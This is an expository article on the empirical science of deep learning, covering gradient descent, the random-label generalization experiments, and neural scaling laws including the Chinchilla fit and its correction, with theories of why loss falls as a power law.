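# The science of deep learning: regularities in how neural networks train, and what they tell us about models

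## How a neural network is trained, and what theory led people to expect

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training changes these values a little at a time until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses networks with many layers, and most current systems that recognize images or write text use it. The training procedure can be described on one page, but people have mostly had to run it to find out what it produces. Earlier theory was wrong on at least one important question. It led people to expect that a network with far more parameters than training examples would do poorly on new examples, but such networks can do well.

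### The procedure

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function f(x; θ), where x is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is the list of all parameters. Usually f is a stack of layers, each multiplying its input by a table of weights and then applying a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The dataset is a collection of inputs x with their correct answers y.

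Training tries to minimize a loss, L(θ), a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on average. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually came next, where a token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a token given probability 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits.

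The learning rule is some version of gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and each step moves every parameter a short way downhill:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here η is the learning rate, which scales each step. For instance, a "network" might have one weight, f(x; w) = wx, and one training example, x = 2 with correct answer y = 6. Its squared-error loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16, and the slope is 2 · (2 − 6) · 2 = −16. With η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 · 16 = 1.8, the output is 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. With η = 0.3, the new weight is 5.8, far past the correct value of 3, and the loss rises to 31.36. Further steps at that rate increase the loss even more. The curvature of this loss (its second derivative) is 8, so the steps converge only if η is below 2/8 = 0.25.

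Real training is larger in scale than this toy example and adds a few things. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners compute it on a small random subset, called a mini-batch, and apply the same update. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives this as the standard rule, called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One full pass through the data is an epoch. Many practitioners also use weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The learning rate, batch size, strength of weight decay and width of the layers are hyperparameters, which people choose before training starts and gradient descent does not update.

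Before training starts, the program typically draws each weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width is another hyperparameter. The computer generates these draws, and the order of the training examples, from a number called the random seed. Runs that differ only in the seed generally end with different weights, and comparing them gives the experimenter some idea of how much of a result is due to chance. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models), used two seeds for each combination of settings in one of its experiments, 96 runs in all. Two seeds is a small sample, but it is enough to catch a result that depends entirely on the random draw.

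### Overfitting and the classical expectation

Low loss on the training examples is worth little by itself and is easy to get, since even a lookup table achieves it. The goal is low error on new examples, so experimenters hold back a test set that they don't use in training. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The difference between the error on the training set and the error on new data is called the generalization gap. Theorists usually assume that the training examples and the new examples are drawn independently from the same source, and nearly everything below depends on that assumption.

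A model has overfitted when it fits its training data well but new data badly. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a sum of polynomials to noisy measurements of a smooth S-shaped curve. With too few polynomials, the fitted curve cannot bend where the true curve does. Adding more brings it closer, but as the number of polynomials approaches the number of measurements, the fitted curve starts following the noise.

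Statisticians split the error accordingly. Imagine collecting many training sets from the same source and fitting the model afresh to each. Bias is the distance between the average of those fits and the truth; variance is the scatter of the fits around their average. For squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where the noise is whatever no model could predict. The classical expectation is that flexible models have low bias and high variance and rigid models the reverse, so that test error traces a U as flexibility grows and the skill lies in stopping at the bottom. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought this analysis to neural networks and concluded that the feedforward networks of the day were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning". The trade-off became standard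 teaching. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) collects statements of it from the field's main textbooks.

The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that holds for any model. It doesn't require variance to rise when bias falls, so it doesn't imply a U-shaped test error curve. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) makes this point and calls for textbooks to be corrected, arguing that researchers saw the trade-off in certain families of models and then treated it as universal.

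Statistical learning theory gave a more rigorous argument for the same expectation. Its central results concern a model class, which is the set of all functions an architecture can express under any setting of its weights. If the class is limited enough, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. The usual measure of how limited a class is is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that its functions can label in every possible way using two labels. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, an early paper in this line, suggests as a rough guide that the number of training examples should be about the number of weights divided by the acceptable error rate, or about ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy.

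Networks that work well are trained on far fewer examples than this rule calls for. At ten images per parameter, a version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 parameters would need about 16 million images. It is trained on the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, which is about 33 parameters per image, and it classifies new photographs with up to 89% accuracy. The rule came from a worst-case analysis, which showed that a smaller sample would be inadequate for some sources of data. A network may still do well with fewer examples because training may confine it to a small, well-behaved part of what it could express.

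### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that possibility directly. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and the labels had no relation to the images. They trained the small Inception network, a small version of AlexNet (an earlier image network) and two plain multilayer networks with 512 units per hidden layer, keeping the hyperparameters they had used for the true labels. The figures below come from runs without weight decay or data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or altered copies of the images). Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

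| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks memorized the random labels, taking only a small constant factor longer than they took to fit the true ones. They also fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels. When only a fraction of the labels were randomized, the networks still fitted every training example, but test error rose steadily with that fraction towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So the networks learned from whatever signal remained and memorized the rest. On ImageNet, with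 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning.

This result makes the older bounds uninformative. Suppose a theorem guarantees, for a given model class and 50,000 examples, that training error and true error differ by at most ε, whatever the source of the data. The gap was about 90 percentage points on randomly labelled photographs, so ε must be at least about 0.9. The same ε applies to correctly labelled photographs, where a bound that loose is useless. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure, has the same problem because it is defined almost exactly as a class's ability to fit random labels. Uniform stability, a bound on how much the result of training can change when one example changes, ignores the labels and so cannot distinguish correctly labelled data from randomly labelled data.

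SGD is also not limited to a small set of simple functions. If it were, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, it would have failed on the random labels, and training error would have been high. Deliberate restraints such as weight decay and data augmentation do not account for the result either. Switching both off lowered the small Inception's test accuracy by about three points, from 89.05% to 85.75%. The drop on ImageNet was larger, 18 points, but the network still classified 59.80% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which did not converge on random labels, so in that case the restraint did prevent the network from fitting them.

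All of this is consistent with the theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues say, the theorems require a limited class, which these networks do not have, and good generalization was always possible without a guarantee. But people had concluded from the theory that networks generalize because their class is small or because something restricts it, and that explanation failed. Zhang and colleagues looked for a replacement in linear models, where SGD started from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit perfectly. Their own results counted against this explanation too, because on a benchmark of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error of such a solution while the size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390.

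Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the whole puzzle is overdrawn. Other kinds of model also fit random labels and generalize on true ones, and an older family of bounds handles both cases. These bounds give each function h a prior weight P(h), fixed before anyone looks at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with n examples,

true error ≤ training error + √( [log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)] / 2n )

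If shorter descriptions get more prior weight, a trained network that compresses into a small file gets a good guarantee on its error, no matter how many functions its architecture could have expressed. But by this formula, a network with no errors on 50,000 images has a guaranteed error below 20% (at δ = 0.05) only if its description takes up less than about 5,800 bits, or some 700 bytes. Related formulas give tighter bounds, and Wilson cites one of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

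Wilson is right that the mathematics was there all along. But the bound applies only once somebody has trained a network and found that it compresses. It doesn't explain why gradient descent on photographs produces compressible networks, which is the fact that most needs explaining. Wilson lists as an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards such networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the length of a description depends on the language chosen for it, so calling a network "simple" explains less than it appears to. The remaining puzzle is narrower and concerns what training does. Double descent, in which test error falls again after the classical U-shaped curve, is part of the same puzzle.

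Many large language models, by contrast, are not overparameterized. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. They also adapted the random-label test to measure capacity. They trained transformers on random strings of increasing total length until the models could store no more, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could store less than 4 gigabytes, while its training text takes up roughly 7 terabytes. The figure is not universal, as *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own small transformers.

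### Regularity, law, mechanism and theory

The random-label experiment needed no new instrument, because the experimenters changed only the labels. Few sciences can run experiments this easily. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write: an experimenter with the weights, the data and the computers can record every weight, gradient and training example, then repeat the run from the same seed or a different one. The obstacle is complexity. Millions or billions of parameters all affect one another's gradients, the outcome depends on the hyperparameters in subtle ways, and nobody has a simple description of what is in a large collection of images or text. Knowing the update rule exactly is therefore not enough to predict the outcome of training, just as knowing Newton's laws is not enough to forecast the weather.

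So people measure, and their findings come in four grades that are easy to run together.

An *observed regularity* is a pattern that recurs across networks, datasets and random seeds. Some regularities can be stated without a formula, such as the fact that standard image networks can fit random labels.

A *fitted law* adds a formula with constants estimated from measurements. The loss of language models falls as a power law in model size, data and computation. Developers use the fitted curves to plan training runs, although according to Simon and colleagues nobody knows why these power laws hold. A fitted law can predict well inside the range of the measurements, and often some way beyond it, without such an explanation.

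A *mechanism* is an account of how the steps of training produce the regularity, specific enough that one could interfere with a step and see the result change. The toy example above diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η. In real networks trained on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss climbs to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Researchers have found a mechanism for why it stops climbing. Past 2/η the weights begin to oscillate, and the oscillation pushes them towards regions of lower curvature. Why the curvature climbs in the first place is much less clear for realistic networks.

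A *theory*, in the strict sense, predicts a number before anyone measures it. For the one-weight network, the learning-rate limit of 0.25 can be derived from the loss function alone, without training the network. A comparable theory of scaling laws would compute the power law's exponent from properties of the data and the architecture, but no existing framework does that reliably across realistic settings.

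Simon and colleagues see an encouraging precedent in physics, where the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm began as observed regularities that physicists explained later. These examples, however, are drawn from the regularities that turned out to matter. Simon and colleagues also point out that most aggregate quantities one can measure during training follow no simple law, or at least do not seem to until somebody plots them against the right variable.

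## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

The best-known fitted law in deep learning takes two numbers, the size of a language model and the amount of text in its training run, and gives the loss at the end of the run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote it as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. The loss is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

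E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters compared with the perfect predictor. The data term, B/D^b, is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Any loss can be split into these three parts. The formula's assumptions are that the size and data terms follow power laws, and that the size term depends only on N and the data term only on D.

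Because the terms add, neither model size nor data can fully make up for a shortage of the other. The loss of a model of fixed size cannot fall below E + A/N^a, however much text it is trained on.

### Splitting a compute budget

For each training token, the forward pass needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations in total. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 1% below and 10% above this approximation.

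Suppose C is fixed. Making the model 1% larger then means training on about 1% fewer tokens. The size term shrinks by about a percent of itself and the data term grows by about b percent of itself. The exchange pays until the two effects are equal, so the best split satisfies

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N_opt ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D_opt ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

Along this path the size term falls in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), and so does the data term. The excess loss is therefore a power law in compute:

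L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

If a and b are equal, model and data should grow at the same rate, each as the square root of compute. If they differ, the resource with the smaller exponent should grow faster, because it must increase more to shrink its term by the same proportion.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding these to E gives a predicted loss of 1.94 nats. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the same formula gives a size term of 0.052, a data term of 0.251 and a loss of 1.99. Training Gopher took about as much compute as training Chinchilla,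 but its developers had made the model too large for that amount of compute.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-fitted the same formula to a reconstruction of the original measurements. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give:

| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Compute exponent ab/(a+b) |
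|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 0.154 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 0.178 |

The two fits predict similar losses but divide them differently. In the re-fit, the data term is less than half as large, and E is larger by most of that difference. For anyone planning a larger run, halving the excess loss takes about 91 times the compute with the original constants, but about 49 times with the re-fitted ones.

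The condition for the best split also reveals a problem with the original constants. With those constants, a times the size term is 0.028 for Chinchilla, while b times the data term is 0.046, so by Hoffmann and colleagues' own formula the model was too large and should have been trained on more text. With the re-fitted constants, the two products are 0.028 and 0.027. The best split at Chinchilla's budget is then about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues used.

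### How researchers fit such a law

The procedure has six steps, and the original study illustrates each of them.

1. Train many models that differ in size and in number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens.
2. Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and a run that stops while the rate is still high ends with a worse loss than it could have had. Hoffmann and colleagues found clear damage when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.
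3. Record N, D and the final loss. When a run goes through its data less than once, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss is also an estimate of the loss on unseen text.
4. Search for the five constants that bring the predicted and observed losses closest together on a logarithmic scale. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss, which penalizes large misses less severely than squared error does, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate. They started the search from 4,500 different points, because a single search can get stuck.
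5. Repeat the fit on random resamples of the runs to see how far the constants move.
6. Predict the result of a larger run, then train it.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two ways that do not use the formula. First, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and read off the size at its lowest point. The optimal model size grew as C^0.49 and the optimal number of tokens as C^0.51. Second, they took the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute, which gave exponents of 0.50 for both. The formula's exponents were only slightly different, at 0.46 and 0.54, but for a model with 67 billion parameters it gave an optimum of 4.1 trillion tokens, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 trillion from the other two methods.

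Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from a published scatter plot, converting the colour of each dot into a loss to within about 0.01. They found that the published value of b had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the original code averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the search stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the original study's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains the implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, which would have needed some 600,000 training runs.

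The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70. It also shows more accurately how loosely data of this kind determine the constants. For example, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

### The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had already shown in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls predictably with model size over many orders of magnitude. Their rule for splitting compute, C, between model size and training data was quite different, with optimal model size growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

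Developers accordingly built large models and trained them on relatively few tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Under the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute should instead make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as many tokens. By this rule, both models were far too large for their training budgets.

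Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used a similar amount of training compute. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large text benchmark, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, where Gopher scored 60.0%. However, they also switched to a different version of the optimizer, which improved smaller models on its own, and they had only two large runs to compare. In a smaller experiment that held more factors fixed, they used 10^21 operations to train each of two models, one near the size that Kaplan's rule recommended (4.74 billion parameters) and one near the size that their own rule recommended (2.80 billion). The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

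Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for why their exponents differed so much from those of Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all models and read off losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. Those readings made short training look worse than it was, and so made extra data look less useful per unit of compute than extra model size.

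Later work attributed most of the discrepancy to other causes. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one choice at a time. Three changes made it agree with Hoffmann's: counting the computation in the model's last layer, shortening the warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero), and tuning the optimizer separately at each model size. Contrary to the original explanation, they found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap to Kaplan leaving out the embedding parameters while using small models. When they simulated Hoffmann's study under those two conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

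Embedding parameters are the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. Their share of a model's parameters falls sharply as the model grows. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 3.2 million entries in a model of width 64, which can be nearly the whole model. At width 1,024 it has 52 million, perhaps a fifth of the total. Leaving these tables out of the parameter count therefore bends the curve at the small end, so a straight line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones.

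### How small the models can be

The three choices that Porian and colleagues identified all matter most in small models. This is a problem because scaling laws are meant to save compute by learning from small models. A survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) concluded that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the problem is how the small models are tuned, not their size.

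They trained transformers at seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. At each size they randomly sampled seven settings, including learning rate, batch size, weight decay and length of warm-up. They tried 826 to 934 configurations at each of the four sizes up to 34 million parameters, 128 each at 67 and 134 million, and 64 at 268 million. They fitted the law to the best loss found at each combination of size and token count, using only the four smallest sizes. They used the 67-million and 134-million models to check choices along the way, and the 268-million models for the final test.

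They then examined what would have happened with less tuning. With 4 configurations per model size, no law was visible. With 16, the losses were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. With the full search, the law's typical error on the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.0045 bits per character. Researchers commonly try a small grid of settings, so many may have concluded that small models follow no law when they had not found good settings.

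Other choices mattered less. Tuning separately for each token count halved the squared error on the test models. Letting the learning rate decay before measuring cut the error by 98%, although the law was recognizable without it. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. That result doesn't contradict the diagnosis of the Kaplan dispute, because Lourie and colleagues measured how well the law predicts losses, whereas the dispute was about how to split a compute budget. The re-fit of Chinchilla showed that two sets of constants can predict nearly the same loss and still give very different splits.

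Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss; at 134 million, 28.1% did. Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss near the optimum. This number fell towards one as models grew. With g such directions and no noise, the gap between the best of M random trials and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/g). By that formula, 14 trials with one effective hyperparameter get as close as 100 trials with two or 858 with three.

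The models that need the most trials also take the least compute to train. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

The method is less reliable for extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each from 128 runs at the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it because each fit had a different estimate of E, the irreducible loss. Small models' losses are far above E, so they provide little information about where the curve flattens out.

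A simplified calculation in the same paper shows how errors grow. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the excess loss at four model sizes, each double the last, as if E were known. An error in the measurement at the largest size causes an equal error in the prediction for a model twice that size. Six doublings beyond the largest size, at about 2 billion parameters, the resulting error is 2.5 times the original. Not knowing E adds further uncertainty.

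Lourie and colleagues tested whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, should go before or after each block of computation. Putting them before scaled better over the sizes tested. When the fitted curves were extended far beyond those sizes, however, the better design depended on whether the two shared one value of E or each had its own. Lourie and colleagues chose "before", which the field had already settled on, partly because "after" was also harder to tune. That choice is sensible, but it rests on evidence near the tested sizes, not on the extrapolated curves. They also kept the random seeds fixed throughout, so the experiment does not separate the effect of settings from the luck of a particular seed.

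### Repeated data and whole loss curves

The formula assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended it to runs that go through the same text several times. They replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* a fitted constant of about 15.4. A repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one when R is small, but its value falls as R grows. Four passes over a text (R = 3) are worth as much as one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth as much as one pass over about 10.6 times as much. No amount of repetition is worth more than about 16.4 times the original text.

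Another extension predicts the loss during training as well as at the end. The difficulty is the learning rate. While it is high, the weights keep bouncing around, and the loss drops quickly once the rate comes down. Two runs can therefore have seen the same number of tokens and have quite different losses. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed

loss at a given step = L₀ + k/T^p − c · Q

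where T is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far and Q measures how much the rate has come down, with each reduction taking effect gradually over the following steps. L₀, k, p and c are fitted constants. At a constant learning rate Q is zero, and an ordinary power law remains. After fitting the constants to one or two training curves, they could predict the curves for other schedules. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed a more elaborate law of this type and used it in reverse: they searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, and it slightly outperformed the usual cosine-shaped schedule when they trained with it.

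Loss curves from models of different sizes coincide when rescaled. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained each model for its compute-optimal length, subtracted the irreducible loss, and rescaled each curve so that both compute and excess loss equalled 1 at the end of training. When the learning rate decayed during training, the rescaled curves differed less between model sizes than between two runs of the same model with different seeds.

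Part of this follows from the formula at the start of the section. At the best split, the size term and the data term stand in the ratio b to a. If the data term after a fraction x of the run is B/(xD)^b, the excess loss relative to its final value is

(b + a · x^(−b)) / (a + b)

and N has dropped out. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, every compute-optimal model should have 14% more excess loss halfway through training than at the end, whatever its size. This calculation ignores the learning-rate schedule, so it cannot explain why the match is as tight as it is. Qiu and colleagues account for that with a model of the noise in SGD. The collapse fails when developers scale the settings badly from one size to the next, which makes it useful as a check: a curve that leaves the common shape is a sign of a badly configured run, visible before the run is over.

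### Where the law breaks

The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their main fit all had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some runs in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, and nobody has explained why. The formula predicts loss badly in this range, though few people would choose to train a model on so little data for its size.

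Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and the best achievable loss bends slightly as models grow. Straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of their data had different slopes. If the bend continues, the optimal models at very large compute budgets are smaller than the law predicts.

The assumption that size and data act separately is also open to doubt. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard formula with one in which the two interact. On one large set of runs, the standard formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error rose from 0.77 inside the fitted range to 2.46 far outside it, so a good fit is weak evidence about predictions several orders of magnitude away. The error of the formula with an interaction rose from 0.41 to 2.32, so it was only slightly more accurate far outside the range. When both were fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection of runs,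 the difference at long range was much larger, with an error of 9.82 for the standard formula and 1.57 for the one with an interaction.

Even where the formula holds, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed amount of training compute. The ratio does not account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. If the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues applied to the previous section's model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, its loss would be 2.02, worse than Chinchilla's 1.97 despite about 20% more training compute. But it would need only about a ninth of the compute for each token it generates. For a model with many users, that saving can easily be worth the extra loss, and developers now overtrain small models deliberately.

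The constants also depend on the training text. On computer code, Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.53 for model size and 0.47 for data, close to their main result, but Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which higher-quality text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Loss may also stop predicting ability when the data changes. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models with equal loss do about equally well on downstream tasks, and those findings hold only when the models are trained on the same data.

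## Why loss follows a power law

The fitted formula doesn't explain why the size and data terms are power laws, or why their exponents have the values they do. In the re-fit of the Chinchilla data, the model-size exponent a was about 0.35 and the data exponent b about 0.37. Some theories derive the exponents from the structure of the data, while others derive them from the network and its training, which implies that the exponents would be the same for a wide range of data.

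### The dimension of the data

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but realistic photographs differ in far fewer ways. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that a trained network maps its inputs onto a smooth surface, the data manifold, with a modest number of dimensions, d. The network then uses its parameters to divide this surface into small regions and fits the answer separately in each.

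If the regions are cubes with side h, covering the surface takes about h^(−d) of them, so with N parameters h shrinks as N^(−1/d). Networks that replace negative numbers with zero compute piecewise linear functions, and a straight-line fit to a smooth curve over a distance h has an error proportional to h². Squaring the error gives h⁴, and therefore

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d), or a ≈ 4/d

The same exponent holds for a language model's loss, because that loss is quadratic in small errors too. The argument also explains why the power law holds over such a long range. Halving h takes 2^d times as many parameters, about a million times as many if d is 20, so a modest improvement in resolution requires increasing model size by many orders of magnitude.

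Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training "student" networks of many sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input features. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring activations in the trained students, and it matched 4/a almost exactly. For language models, however, they measured a dimension of at least 90, while the exponent known at the time, 0.076, gives 4/a ≈ 53. This result is consistent with the theory, which only requires a to be at least 4/d, because a function with simple structure can be learned faster. But Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.076 without allowing for an irreducible loss. The later value of 0.35 gives 4/a ≈ 11, so far below the measured dimension that the theory's lower bound on a is too loose to be of much use.

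*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. The distance from a new example to its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so b should also be inversely proportional to d. In their experiments, switching image datasets or adding noise to the images changed the exponents strongly, but merging the classes into broader ones did not, which fits the theory that the inputs set the exponent. But on standard image datasets, the relation between b and the measured dimension was much less clear than in the teacher-student experiments.

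Bahri and colleagues also identified exponents of exactly 1, which need no special property of the data. If the model's size is fixed and the amount of data, D, keeps growing, the trained network approaches a limit, and the remaining gap in loss, which comes from sampling noise, is proportional to 1/D. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that in linear models the exponent for the resource in short supply depends on the data, while the exponents for the other resources are 1. The data-dependent exponent can be calculated from how quickly the variance of the data falls from one component to the next. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to weakly nonlinear networks, but language models are far from linear.

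### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the smooth surface with a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. One skill might be closing a bracket, another continuing a numbered list. They assume that a network learns the skills in order of how often the text requires them, and that the frequency of the k-th skill follows a power law:

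p_k ∝ k^(−(1+a))

Suppose that each missing skill costs the same amount of loss whenever the text calls for it. A network with the first n skills then has an excess loss equal to the total frequency of all the others:

L − E ∝ Σ p_k over k > n ≈ ∫ k^(−(1+a)) dk from n to ∞ = n^(−a)/a

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−a). With a = 0.35, doubling the number of skills learned removes 22% of the excess loss. A network may learn each skill suddenly, but the total loss over many skills falls smoothly.

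The same assumptions fix the data exponent. Suppose a network needs to see a skill some minimum number of times before it learns it. The n-th skill turns up about D · n^(−(1+a)) times in D tokens, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and

L − E ∝ D^(−a/(1+a)), or b = a/(1+a)

For a = 0.35 this gives b = 0.26, well below the re-fitted value of 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that, more generally, the model predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a rival model in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, which makes the two exponents equal. Equal exponents are closer to the published fits, though the paper does not claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

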